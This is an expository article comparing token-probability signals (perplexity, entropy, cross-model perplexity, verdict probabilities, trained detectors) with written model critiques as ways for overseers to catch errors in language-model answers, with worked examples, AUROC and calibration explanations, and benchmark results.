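# Token probabilities and written critiques as ways to catch language-model errors

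## What an overseer can see, and how error detection is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and it writes false statements as fluently as true ones. Error detection is the task of identifying which of its outputs are wrong when the right answers aren't available. An overseer, who may be a person or an automated system acting for one, can either read the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text it wrote or ask a model for a written critique of the output. The generator is the model that wrote the output, and the critic is the model that checks it. The critic may be the generator itself.

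Suppose someone asks a model which body of water the Volga flows into, and it answers "The Black Sea" instead of the Caspian. The overseer does not know the answer, has a few thousand other answers to check the same day, and must decide whether to send this one to a human reviewer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) describe the same problem in high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance, where there is too much output for people to read all of it and random spot checks are unlikely to be enough. They want a score for every answer, so that reviewers can spend their time on the doubtful ones.

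### Token probabilities, perplexity and entropy

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one.

The log probability (or "logprob") of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

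Suppose the model gave "The" a probability of 0.9, "Black" 0.1 and "Sea" 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. As an error score this number has a flaw that Bouchard and Chauhan point out: it penalises a long answer against a short one that means the same. The geometric mean of the token probabilities removes most of the effect of length. Here it is the cube root of 0.072, or about 0.42. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, about 2.4. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

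perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N) = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

In the example, the three log probabilities are −0.11, −2.30 and −0.22. Their average is −0.88, and exp(0.88) is 2.4 again. A model that chose every token from 2.4 equally likely options would have a perplexity of 2.4. Perplexity is always at least 1 and has no upper limit.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so many high-probability tokens can mask an improbable one. If the model puts the same mistake in a full sentence, adding seven tokens with probability 0.99 each, the perplexity drops from 2.4 to about 1.3 although the answer is just as wrong. Some detectors therefore use the least probable token instead of the average. That token is "Black" in both versions, with a negative log probability of 2.30.

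Entropy measures something slightly different: how widely the model spreads its probability at one step, whichever token it then writes. With p(v) for the probability of token v, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

If the model had given "Caspian" a probability of 0.9 and "Black" 0.1, the entropy at that step would be 0.33. An even split would give 0.69, and certainty would give 0. The two measures can disagree. If a model strongly favours "Caspian" but happens to draw "Black", the entropy at that step is low even though the token is very surprising.

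Neither number shows what the alternatives were. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" with one that splits it between "big" and "huge". The probabilities can be identical, yet only the split between "big" and "small" concerns a fact. In the Volga answer, likewise, a split between "Black" and "Caspian" is a warning, while a split between "The" and "It" as the opening word means very little. If the model had given "Black" a probability of 0.95, the answer would be a confident error, and no score built on the generator's own probabilities would flag it.

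### Levels of access

What an overseer can compute depends on what the model's maker discloses, which may be only text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model in this strict sense as one that takes in text, processes it out of view and returns text, as ChatGPT does in a browser. An overseer can still ask such a model how sure it is and get a stated confidence, which is a number or hedging phrase written by the model. But a written "90%" may not match the probability behind the answer. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model cannot directly read its own output distribution.

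Some model makers also give the overseer the probability of each token the model wrote, along with the K most likely candidates at that step and their probabilities. Goldshtein and colleagues use K = 10, which they consider realistic for deployment. The overseer can then compute the perplexity of the generator's answer exactly, but can only estimate entropy because the probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary are missing.

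An overseer can read every token probability from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The overseer can then compute entropy exactly and score text that the model did not write, such as another model's answer. Cross-model perplexity is based on this kind of scoring. The overseer can also read the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, on which researchers train small classifiers called probes.

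Papers use different names for these levels. Bouchard and Chauhan call token probabilities "white-box", reserve "black-box" for methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, and put methods that use a model as a judge in a separate class. Goldshtein and colleagues call token probabilities "gray-box", reserve "white-box" for activations, and use "black-box" for methods that work on text. A claim that white-box methods beat black-box methods can therefore mean different things in two papers. Here, a white-box signal is a score computed from token probabilities. A black-box check uses only the text a model returns, so written critiques are black-box checks.

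### Which closed models return probabilities in late 2026

The middle level of access, a few top probabilities from a closed model, has become less available. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date, on 3 September, the company's *Changelog* (2026) listed the loss of log probabilities among the changes developers should expect. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows requests for log probabilities only when reasoning effort, which controls how much step-by-step reasoning the model does before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't have the "none" setting, so it doesn't return log probabilities either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that they return log probabilities when a developer switches reasoning off.

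Where OpenAI returns log probabilities, it provides them for at most 20 candidate tokens per position, and sometimes fewer, according to its developer reference page *Create chat completion*. In practice, access has been less reliable. By the end of March 2026, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* had tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They got log probabilities for the tokens the models wrote, but on most of these models, requesting two or more candidates per position caused a server error. Goldshtein and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 for their closed-model experiment.

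Google has also stopped providing log probabilities in its newer Gemini models. It had earlier promoted the feature in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers with sample code that prints the log probabilities of each chosen token and its alternatives. Users of the Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now returned an error message that log probabilities were unsupported. When a developer with the user name J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, the reply was that models in the 3.X series intentionally no longer return them. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one is consistent with the error message.

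J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since 18 September, Google (2026) has limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so a new project cannot rely on them. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, provides log probabilities. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still describes a field that requests between 1 and 20 candidates per step, but it does not list which models support it.

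OpenAI's notices don't explain why it withholds token probabilities that its models compute anyway. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user guessed that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to keep information about special tokens out of the published probabilities, and dropped the feature along with that calculation. Another possible motive, also unconfirmed, is protection against copying, since an imitator can learn far more from a list of candidate words with probabilities than from a single chosen word.

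An overseer who wants token probabilities from the GPT-6 family has to pick one of the cheaper models and turn its reasoning off. Getting them from a model at full strength mostly requires open weights. This raises two separate questions about their value. The first is whether a given model catches more errors with its probabilities than without them. The second is whether the best open-weight model with its probabilities catches more errors than the best closed model without them. Even if probabilities help every model that offers them, a closed model could still catch more errors if it is a sufficiently better critic.

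### AUROC: does the score put wrong answers above right ones?

The usual measure for comparing error detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Suppose a detector scores five answers. The two wrong ones get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

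The curve in the name comes from varying a threshold. If the overseer sends every answer scoring above 0.6 to review, the reviewers see one of the two errors and no right answers. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, they see both errors and one of the three right answers, which is a false alarm. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers flagged at every possible threshold, and the area under it is again 5/6. AUROC therefore measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold.

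Goldshtein and colleagues tested three open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, on three question-answering benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, the best of several simple statistics, such as the mean or minimum token probability, had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.67. The average was about 0.60, which is not much better than chance. A neural network trained on the whole sequence of probabilities averaged 0.72, and their own detector, which also uses the identities of the candidate tokens, averaged 0.79. On GPT-4.1, where the overseer sees only the top candidates, adding token identities to the probabilities raised the average from 0.67 to 0.72, although it made no real difference on one of the three benchmarks. Performance therefore depends on how a method uses the token probabilities, and a weak result for plain perplexity does not settle how much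 information they contain.

AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are, which greatly affects the reviewer's workload. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, reviewers receive 240 errors and 70 false alarms. If only 20 are wrong, they receive 16 errors and 98 false alarms. The detector and its AUROC are the same in both cases, but in the second about six of every seven flagged answers are correct.

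### Calibration: does the number mean what it appears to mean?

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes. For example, when a well-calibrated critic gives answers a 30% chance of error, about 30% of them are wrong. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with its actual error rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

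AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. If the five scores above are divided by ten, the wrong answers have 0.09 and 0.04, the right ones have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and five of the six pairs are still in order. But read as probabilities of error, the new scores average under 5%, when two of the five answers are wrong. Conversely, a critic that gives all five answers a 40% chance of error matches the overall error rate exactly but has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

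Perplexity is on the wrong scale for calibration. Bouchard and Chauhan observe that the average negative log probability, from which perplexity is calculated, has no upper bound and is better for ranking answers than for reading on its own. They prefer scores between 0 and 1, such as the geometric mean. These are easier to read, but they are still not probabilities of being right. The 0.42 for "The Black Sea" measures how expected the wording was, and a true answer in an unusual phrasing could score the same. To turn such a score into a chance of error, someone has to grade a sample of answers and fit the score to the results. The fit may not hold for a different subject or model, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that makers of closed models can change them without notice.

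How much calibration matters depends on the decision. An overseer with time to review 50 answers out of 1,000 only needs the scores to rank the answers by risk of error, and can review the top 50. A hospital that wants a doctor to see every answer with more than a 5% chance of error also needs the scores to be calibrated, so that about 5% of answers given a 5% chance of error are wrong.

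## The case for reading token probabilities

A critic asked whether an answer is wrong computes a probability for "yes" and for "no" before it writes either word. An overseer who receives only the word can't tell a 51% "yes" from a 99% one. Suppose the five scores in the AUROC example were a critic's probabilities for "yes": 0.9 and 0.4 for the wrong answers, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the right ones. Their AUROC was 0.83. If the critic returns only a word, with "yes" for probabilities above 0.5, one answer gets a "yes" and the other four tie. AUROC drops to 0.75, and an overseer with time to review two answers has to pick the second at random from those four. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking models' reasoning, leaves the bare yes/no verdict out of its main results because it produces so many ties.

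Ratings on a scale lose information in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a critic repeatedly rated a correct and an incorrect attempt at a task. The method averages all ratings on the scale, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If the critic gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.4. Averaging removed every tie between the two attempts. The correct attempt scored higher in 69 of 100 runs on a five-point scale and in 77 on a 20-point scale. The incorrect attempt scored higher in the remaining runs.

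Reading token probabilities also takes little computation. The generator computes them anyway as it writes, so an overseer who can see them only has to do some arithmetic. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, measured about 80 microseconds per score for their detector, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten answers to the same question, took at least ten seconds. Reading a second model's probabilities takes more computation, but that model only has to process the finished answer once and writes nothing. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, estimate that having the second model write a rating or critique takes ten to a hundred times as much computation.

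Perhaps the best argument is that an overseer can measure a model's uncertainty without the model having to express it in words. Gorbett and Jana gave second models the answers that other models had given to multiple-choice questions. When they asked the second model whether the answer was correct and read the probability of "yes", the mean AUROC was 0.518, barely better than guessing. When they read the probability the second model assigned to the answer itself, it was 0.749. The models, the answers and the amount of computation were about the same in both cases. The second models' probabilities for the answers therefore contained information about correctness that the direct question didn't elicit.

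### Whose probabilities, and over what

Token probabilities can come from different models and apply to different pieces of text:

| Signal | Whose probabilities | Over what | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or entropy of the answer | the generator's | its own answer | none |
| Cross-model perplexity or entropy | a second model's | the generator's answer | one reading |
| Verdict probability | a critic's | the words "yes" and "no" | one reading |

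It is also possible to compute the perplexity of the reasoning that a critic writes before its verdict.

The probability a model assigns to an answer applies to a particular wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans made this objection early on, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). A model can be confident in a claim and still give each way of phrasing it a low probability. Some questions also have many right answers. If a model that can reliably identify primes is asked to name any prime number below 208, it may spread its probability over dozens of them, and whichever one it writes will look doubtful.

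Lin and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3. They compared the probability of its answer with a confidence that they had trained it to write out. They scored each by the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, in percent, so lower is better. On questions with several right answers, the written confidence scored 22.0 and the answer's probability 37.4, worse than the 34.1 from giving every answer the same fixed confidence. On multiplication and division, the answer's probability did better, scoring 10.4, while the written confidence scored 15.5, no better than a fixed confidence. The comparison somewhat favours the written confidence, since GPT-3 was trained for it and not for the other signal. Still, it shows that the generator's probabilities are most useful when a question has only one right answer.

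A second model's probabilities are also over wordings, but they can reveal confident errors. Cross-model perplexity uses the same formula as ordinary perplexity with the second model's probabilities q₁ to q_N in place of the generator's. Each qᵢ is the probability that the second model gives to the i-th token of the generator's answer, given the question and the answer up to that point:

cross-model perplexity = exp( −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N )

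Cross-model entropy is the average of the second model's entropies H₁ to H_N at the same positions:

cross-model entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Suppose the generator wrongly answers that the Volga flows into the Black Sea, and gives "The" a probability of 0.9, "Black" 0.95 and "Sea" 0.8. Its own perplexity is 1.1, close to the minimum, so the answer looks safe. A second model that favors "Caspian" might give the same tokens 0.9, 0.01 and 0.8, for a cross-model perplexity of 5.2. Cross-model entropy would probably miss this error, because it measures how widely the second model spreads its probability, and a model that puts nearly all of it on "Caspian" has low entropy at that step.

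### The verdict probability

To get a verdict probability, the overseer asks a critic whether an answer is wrong and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

verdict probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The division is necessary because a critic rarely puts all its probability on the two words. It might give "yes" 0.56, "no" 0.24 and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, such as the opening word of a longer reply. The verdict probability is then 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, so that "Yes" and "yes" count together. Many researchers instead ask the critic whether the answer is right, and the error score is then one minus the result.

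The idea dates from 2022, when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write "True" or "False" after its own answers and read the probability of "True". Shortly afterwards, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried it without that training in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They let a model answer a question, showed it the question again with its "proposed answer", and offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability of the first option P(True), a name many later papers use. Their models had up to 52 billion parameters and had learned only to predict text.

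Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, although for the largest model it still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, but the examples improved AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, more for trivia and arithmetic than for maths word problems and programming. Larger models were better judges. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily than larger models' answers, which is discouraging for the prospect of checking a strong generator with a weaker critic.

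The same paper gives early evidence that a generator's own uncertainty can be a poor sign of error. Kadavath and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and estimated the entropy over whole answers. On programming problems, entropy became a worse signal of correctness as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

It is unclear how much of the 2022 result carries over to current models, which have had a lot of post-training. Kadavath and colleagues already expected such training to harm calibration. It can also leave very little gradation in the token probabilities. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, used several open-weight models as critics. With Gemma, Google's open-weight family, the losing verdict word was missing from the 100 most likely tokens in 84% to 99% of verdicts. In a sample where its exact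 probability was recovered, the median was one in ten billion.

The usual formula scores such verdicts at almost exactly 1 or 0, so the paper also records the log-odds, ln P(yes) − ln P(no), which rank answers in the same order but better distinguish nearly equal scores. If the losing "no" has a probability of one in a hundred million for one answer and one in ten billion for another, both verdict probabilities round to 1, but the log-odds are 18.4 and 23.0. An overseer can compute log-odds with an open-weight model, but a service that returns at most 20 candidates would usually omit the losing word. Even with the exact probabilities, the paper found the scores of Gemma and Llama, Meta's open-weight family, too close to binary to support a tuned threshold, so it used the more likely word as the verdict.

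Letting the critic reason in writing first creates a different problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) observes that such a critic decides in its written reasoning, so the verdict token merely copies that decision.

### Cross-model perplexity in practice

Gorbett and Jana ran the most detailed comparison of these signals. They used seven open-weight, instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion), Gemma 3 (270 million), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). Each test used 14 or 15 pairs of these models, each with a generator and a second model that was at least as accurate. Some pairs matched a small generator with a large second model, and others matched two models of similar size from different families.

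The four test settings had up to 2,000 questions each. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, which the models answered with and without a supporting text. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, for which the generator wrote out its reasoning.

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 over all 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the generator's own entropy, and it beat the other signals from a single reading in 12 of them. The gap was widest when Qwen-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, where cross-model perplexity scored 0.896 and OLMo's entropy scored 0.503. OLMo's entropy was barely better than chance at finding its own errors, but most of those errors had high perplexity under Qwen. Gorbett and Jana also sorted the answers of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into fifths, with Qwen-7B as the checker. The smaller model's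 accuracy was 74 percentage points higher in the fifth with the lowest cross-model perplexity than in the fifth with the highest. Sorting by its own entropy gave a difference of 23 points.

The next table shows mean AUROC for pairs in which the second model's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points. Gorbett and Jana tested two more methods on these pairs. In one, the second model also answers the question, and a mismatch with the generator's answer counts as a warning. In the other, known as semantic entropy, the generator answers ten times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups.

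| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's perplexity | 0.601 | 0.681 | 0.701 | 0.533 |
| Generator's entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verdict probability | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model answers afresh | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
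| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

No single probability signal is best in every setting. On TriviaQA without a supporting text, the generator's entropy beat both cross-model signals, and it also led over all 15 pairs, with 0.779 against 0.750 for cross-model perplexity. This makes sense if a model that has to recall a fact it doesn't know tends to spread probability over several candidates, since its own entropy then shows the uncertainty and a second model is less necessary.

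The verdict probability did badly in every setting except GSM8K, and even that result is unreliable. It averaged about 0.63 on eight GSM8K pairs in the main comparison, but 0.463 on the same pairs in a separate test, so small changes in the set-up apparently matter a lot. The models were also small and had no examples in the prompt, whereas the best results of Kadavath and colleagues came from a larger model with 20 examples. However, *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) reports similar weakness in another experiment. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters judged their own answers on three datasets, and the verdict probability had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.66.

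Qwen-7B solved 90% of the GSM8K problems, yet its verdict probabilities had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.75, depending on the generator. When it answered the problems afresh, comparing its answers with the generator's gave an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. These results don't fit very well with Gorbett and Jana's suggestion that a model which can't solve a problem can't judge a solution either. More likely, Qwen-7B needed to work through the problem, which it could do when answering afresh but not when it had to give a verdict immediately.

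Cross-model perplexity shares this handicap on GSM8K, where it reached 0.623 against 0.898 for answering afresh. Another reason may be that the second model scores each token given everything before it, including the generator's mistakes. If the generator writes that Anna has 12 apples when she has 15, only the "12" should be surprising, because the later steps and the wrong final answer follow from it. That one token then has little effect on an average over as many as 256 tokens. Scoring only the final number lowered the average AUROC over eight pairs from 0.663 to 0.618.

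These results weaken the argument from graded scores. Checking whether two answers match produces only a single bit, but it had a higher mean AUROC than cross-model perplexity in all four settings. The difference was tiny on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749) because the answer is one letter, and the second model's probability for that letter is almost the same as its own answer. On GSM8K the single bit was far better because the second model had done more work to produce it. The check also needs only text, so an overseer could run it with a closed model. Cross-model perplexity still takes less computation, because the second model writes nothing.

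### When the second model's surprise is misleading

Cross-model perplexity can only reveal an error that the second model would not make itself. If the second model would also write that the Volga flows into the Black Sea, it gives "Black" a high probability, and the cross-model perplexity is about 1.1, the same as the generator's own. How strong the second model has to be depends on the task. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no relation between AUROC and the accuracy gap between the two models (a correlation of 0.12), and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families, which seem to make different mistakes. On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63. That task requires the second model to have learned facts that the generator hasn't, and a model of the same size often lacks the same facts.

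Perplexity can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging a right answer because its wording is unexpected. Suppose the generator answers "Into the Caspian", but the second model gives "The" the highest probability as the first word. It might give "Into" a probability of 0.005, "the" 0.95 and "Caspian" 0.97. The cross-model perplexity is then 6.0, higher than the 5.2 for "The Black Sea". The high score comes from the first word, even though the second model gives the correct name a high probability. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to unexpected wording, because it doesn't depend directly on the probability of the word the generator chose.

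In one case cross-model perplexity did worse than guessing. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with a supporting text, AUROC was 0.42, so right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the similarity of the two models, whose accuracies were only one percentage point apart. That is probably not the whole explanation, because shared ignorance alone should push AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.30, while its entropy reached 0.847. The two measures should roughly agree here, because Mistral always wrote its most likely token, which should have a low probability only where the model was unsure. Their opposite results suggest that some detail of wording, tokenisation or scoring distorted the perplexities.

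Results in the same setting with OLMo-7B as generator and Qwen-7B as second model also support this reading. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.466, while cross-model entropy scored 0.843 and comparing OLMo's answers with Qwen's own scored 0.849. Qwen's outputs evidently contained enough information to spot many of OLMo's errors, but perplexity didn't capture it.

Perplexity also reflects style. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of models that check each other's solutions, measured the probability each checker assigned to each solution. This was meant to show how similar two models are, but it also depended on how predictable the text was. Most checkers assigned higher probabilities to Llama 3's short, conventional solutions than to DeepSeek's long ones, which backtrack a lot. An overseer who compares answers from several generators by cross-model perplexity would therefore tend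 to flag the model whose style is unconventional. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose text they assigned higher probabilities. In those cases, cross-model perplexity and the checker's verdict are likely to miss the same errors.

Averages can make cross-model perplexity look better than it is. For Llama-8B's answers on TriviaQA, Gorbett and Jana report a mean cross-model perplexity of 46,000 when only the generator was wrong and 97 when both models were right. The generator's entropy differed by a factor of 1.6 between the same two cases. Yet with a supporting text, the generator's entropy had the higher AUROC for this pair, 0.859 against 0.772. Because perplexity has no upper limit, a few extreme values can dominate the mean even when many other errors go undetected.

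### Detectors trained on a generator's probabilities

If a service returns only a few token probabilities for the generator's answer, an overseer can still try to use them better than perplexity does. Moslonka and colleagues start with the K most likely candidates at each step. They compute the entropy from these alone and average it over the answer's N tokens, which gives the entropy production rate:

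entropy production rate = −(1/N) Σⱼ Σₖ pₖⱼ log₂ pₖⱼ

Here pₖⱼ is the probability of the k-th most likely candidate at step j. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary does little harm. In a sample of 180,000 tokens from one model, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001.

The learned version by Moslonka and colleagues gives each rank its own weight, so that probability on the second candidate can count differently from probability on the tenth. For each rank it uses both the average contribution over the answer and the largest one, because uncertainty at a single token may be the only sign of an error. With K = 15, there are 31 parameters, which they fit by logistic regression to answers labelled right or wrong. They consider a few hundred to a few thousand labelled answers a realistic amount.

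They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the plain entropy production rate had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81, and the learned version between 0.82 and 0.86. SelfCheckGPT, using ten answers per question, scored between 0.70 and 0.81. The learned detector had a lower AUROC, between 0.65 and 0.73, on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions that it hadn't seen in training. When Moslonka and colleagues varied K on TriviaQA, performance levelled off at around eight to ten candidates, so on that test the detector lost little from seeing so few.

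The method also produces a score for each token, which can show a reader where in the answer the model was uncertain. People who reviewed these scores found 78% of them acceptable. But Moslonka and colleagues found that the method also flagged uncertainty about phrasing, especially at the start of an answer.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues replace the 31 weights with LOS-Net, a small neural network of about a million parameters. At each step it receives the sorted probabilities of the top candidates, along with the probability and rank of the token that the model wrote. The rank distinguishes a token that had the highest probability in a flat distribution, at 0.1, from one that had 0.1 when a different token had 0.8. LOS-Net beat every simple statistic for two models on three datasets, by 0.02 to 0.33. It also beat a network that received only the written token's probability and rank, without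 the other candidates' probabilities, by 0.02 to 0.06.

However, LOS-Net transfers poorly to a new model or dataset without further training. It detected errors better than chance, but no better than simple probability statistics. After less than a minute of extra training, which requires labelled answers from the new model or dataset, it beat those statistics in 15 of 18 cases when the model changed and in 15 of 18 when the dataset changed.

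Goldshtein and colleagues improved on this probability-only network by adding the identities of the candidate tokens. Their detector, GURI, identifies each token by a fixed list of random numbers. A small network combines each list with the token's probability, and a larger one processes the resulting sequence for the whole answer. The lists don't encode meaning, such as the fact that "big" and "small" are opposites, so GURI has to learn from labelled answers which candidates tend to accompany errors. Surprisingly, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, random lists worked better than lists taken from another model's learned representations of words. Most of the benefit came from identifying the candidates that the generator didn't write, and GURI did just as well without the identity of the written token.

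With token identities included, the detector also transferred better between models. When trained on one model's answers and applied to another's, GURI beat the best simple statistic in 17 of 18 cases, while LOS-Net did so in 7. Transfer between datasets was harder, with an average AUROC of about 0.53 when only one of the two datasets came with supporting texts. The labels are also somewhat doubtful. Goldshtein and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer as a string, so a refusal normally counted as an error. A detector given the words a model was considering may have learned partly to recognise refusals, which an overseer could spot without it.

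Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that these detectors, like any score built on the generator's own probabilities, can miss confident errors. They also tested only short answers from mid-sized models, so it is still unclear how well their method works on the long reasoning of current models.

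## The case for written critiques

A confident error barely shows in the generator's own probabilities, but a critic may still find it by working through the answer. The critic can redo a calculation, check a claim against a source or trace a program line by line before giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana's maths results suggest that this work helps, since Qwen-7B detected errors far better when it solved the problems itself than when it gave an immediate verdict.

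A critic also needs only text, so an overseer can use the strongest model available, including closed models such as GPT-6 Astra that return no log probabilities. A critique is useful to a human reviewer because it identifies a sentence and explains what is supposedly wrong with it. A reviewer who receives a perplexity of 5.2 knows only that some wording was unexpected.

### From prompt to verdict

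*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test problems with expert-marked errors, uses a typical critique prompt. The critic receives a problem and a proposed solution, and must say whether the solution is correct or flawed. It first breaks the problem into parts. It then goes through the solution step by step, looking for subtle errors, common mistakes and edge cases, and checks whether the final answer follows. Finally, it summarises the errors it claims to have found and where they are, and ends with a one-word verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Other prompts differ in how much of this they spell out, and an experiment described below compares four of them on labelling tasks.

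Suppose a shop cuts the price of an €80 coat by 25% and later raises the sale price by 25%. Asked for the final price, the generator writes three steps: the cut takes off €20, which leaves €60; the rise adds €20; the coat now costs €80. A critique might read:

> Step 1 is correct. Step 2 takes 25% of the original €80, but the rise applies to the sale price of €60, so the rise is €15. Step 3 carries the mistake over. The coat costs €75. I judge the solution flawed, with a 99% probability of error.

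An overseer can avoid the ties that bare verdicts produce by asking for an error estimate like the one at the end of the critique. That number is a stated confidence and may be badly calibrated. The rest of the critique is easier to trust because a reviewer who overlooked step 2 can confirm the mistake with one multiplication.

The main theoretical argument for critiques is that confirming an error takes less effort than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a bug in a program. They acknowledge that the argument has limits. A critique of a plan to solve climate change, for instance, may rest on an economic claim that is as hard to check as the plan itself.

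### Critiques help people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to imitate human-written critiques. The models criticised summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In the main experiment, paid labellers listed all the flaws they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the best model, which they could adopt or edit.

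Labellers with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers working alone. Those numbers could be inflated, because someone who sees a list of plausible complaints may accept wrong ones. The experiment therefore included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of those summaries also judged the labellers' complaints, and considered 71% valid with critiques and 73% without. So the critiques helped labellers find more real flaws without making them noticeably more likely to accept wrong complaints. However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and the model's critiques were much less helpful than human ones.

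Summaries from better models were harder to criticise, partly because they had fewer flaws. Labellers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. But even among summaries in which labellers had found a flaw, a given critic was helpful less often when a larger model had written the summary. Larger critics more than offset this in the experiment, although Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect that to continue.

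An early experiment compared two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question, one using a model's probabilities and the other using the same model without them. The first method picked the answer with the lower verdict probability. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a human judged which critique, if valid, described the more severe flaw. On summaries, the verdict probability led to better choices, even though the critique method had a human's help, and larger models did not narrow the gap. The verdict probability also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

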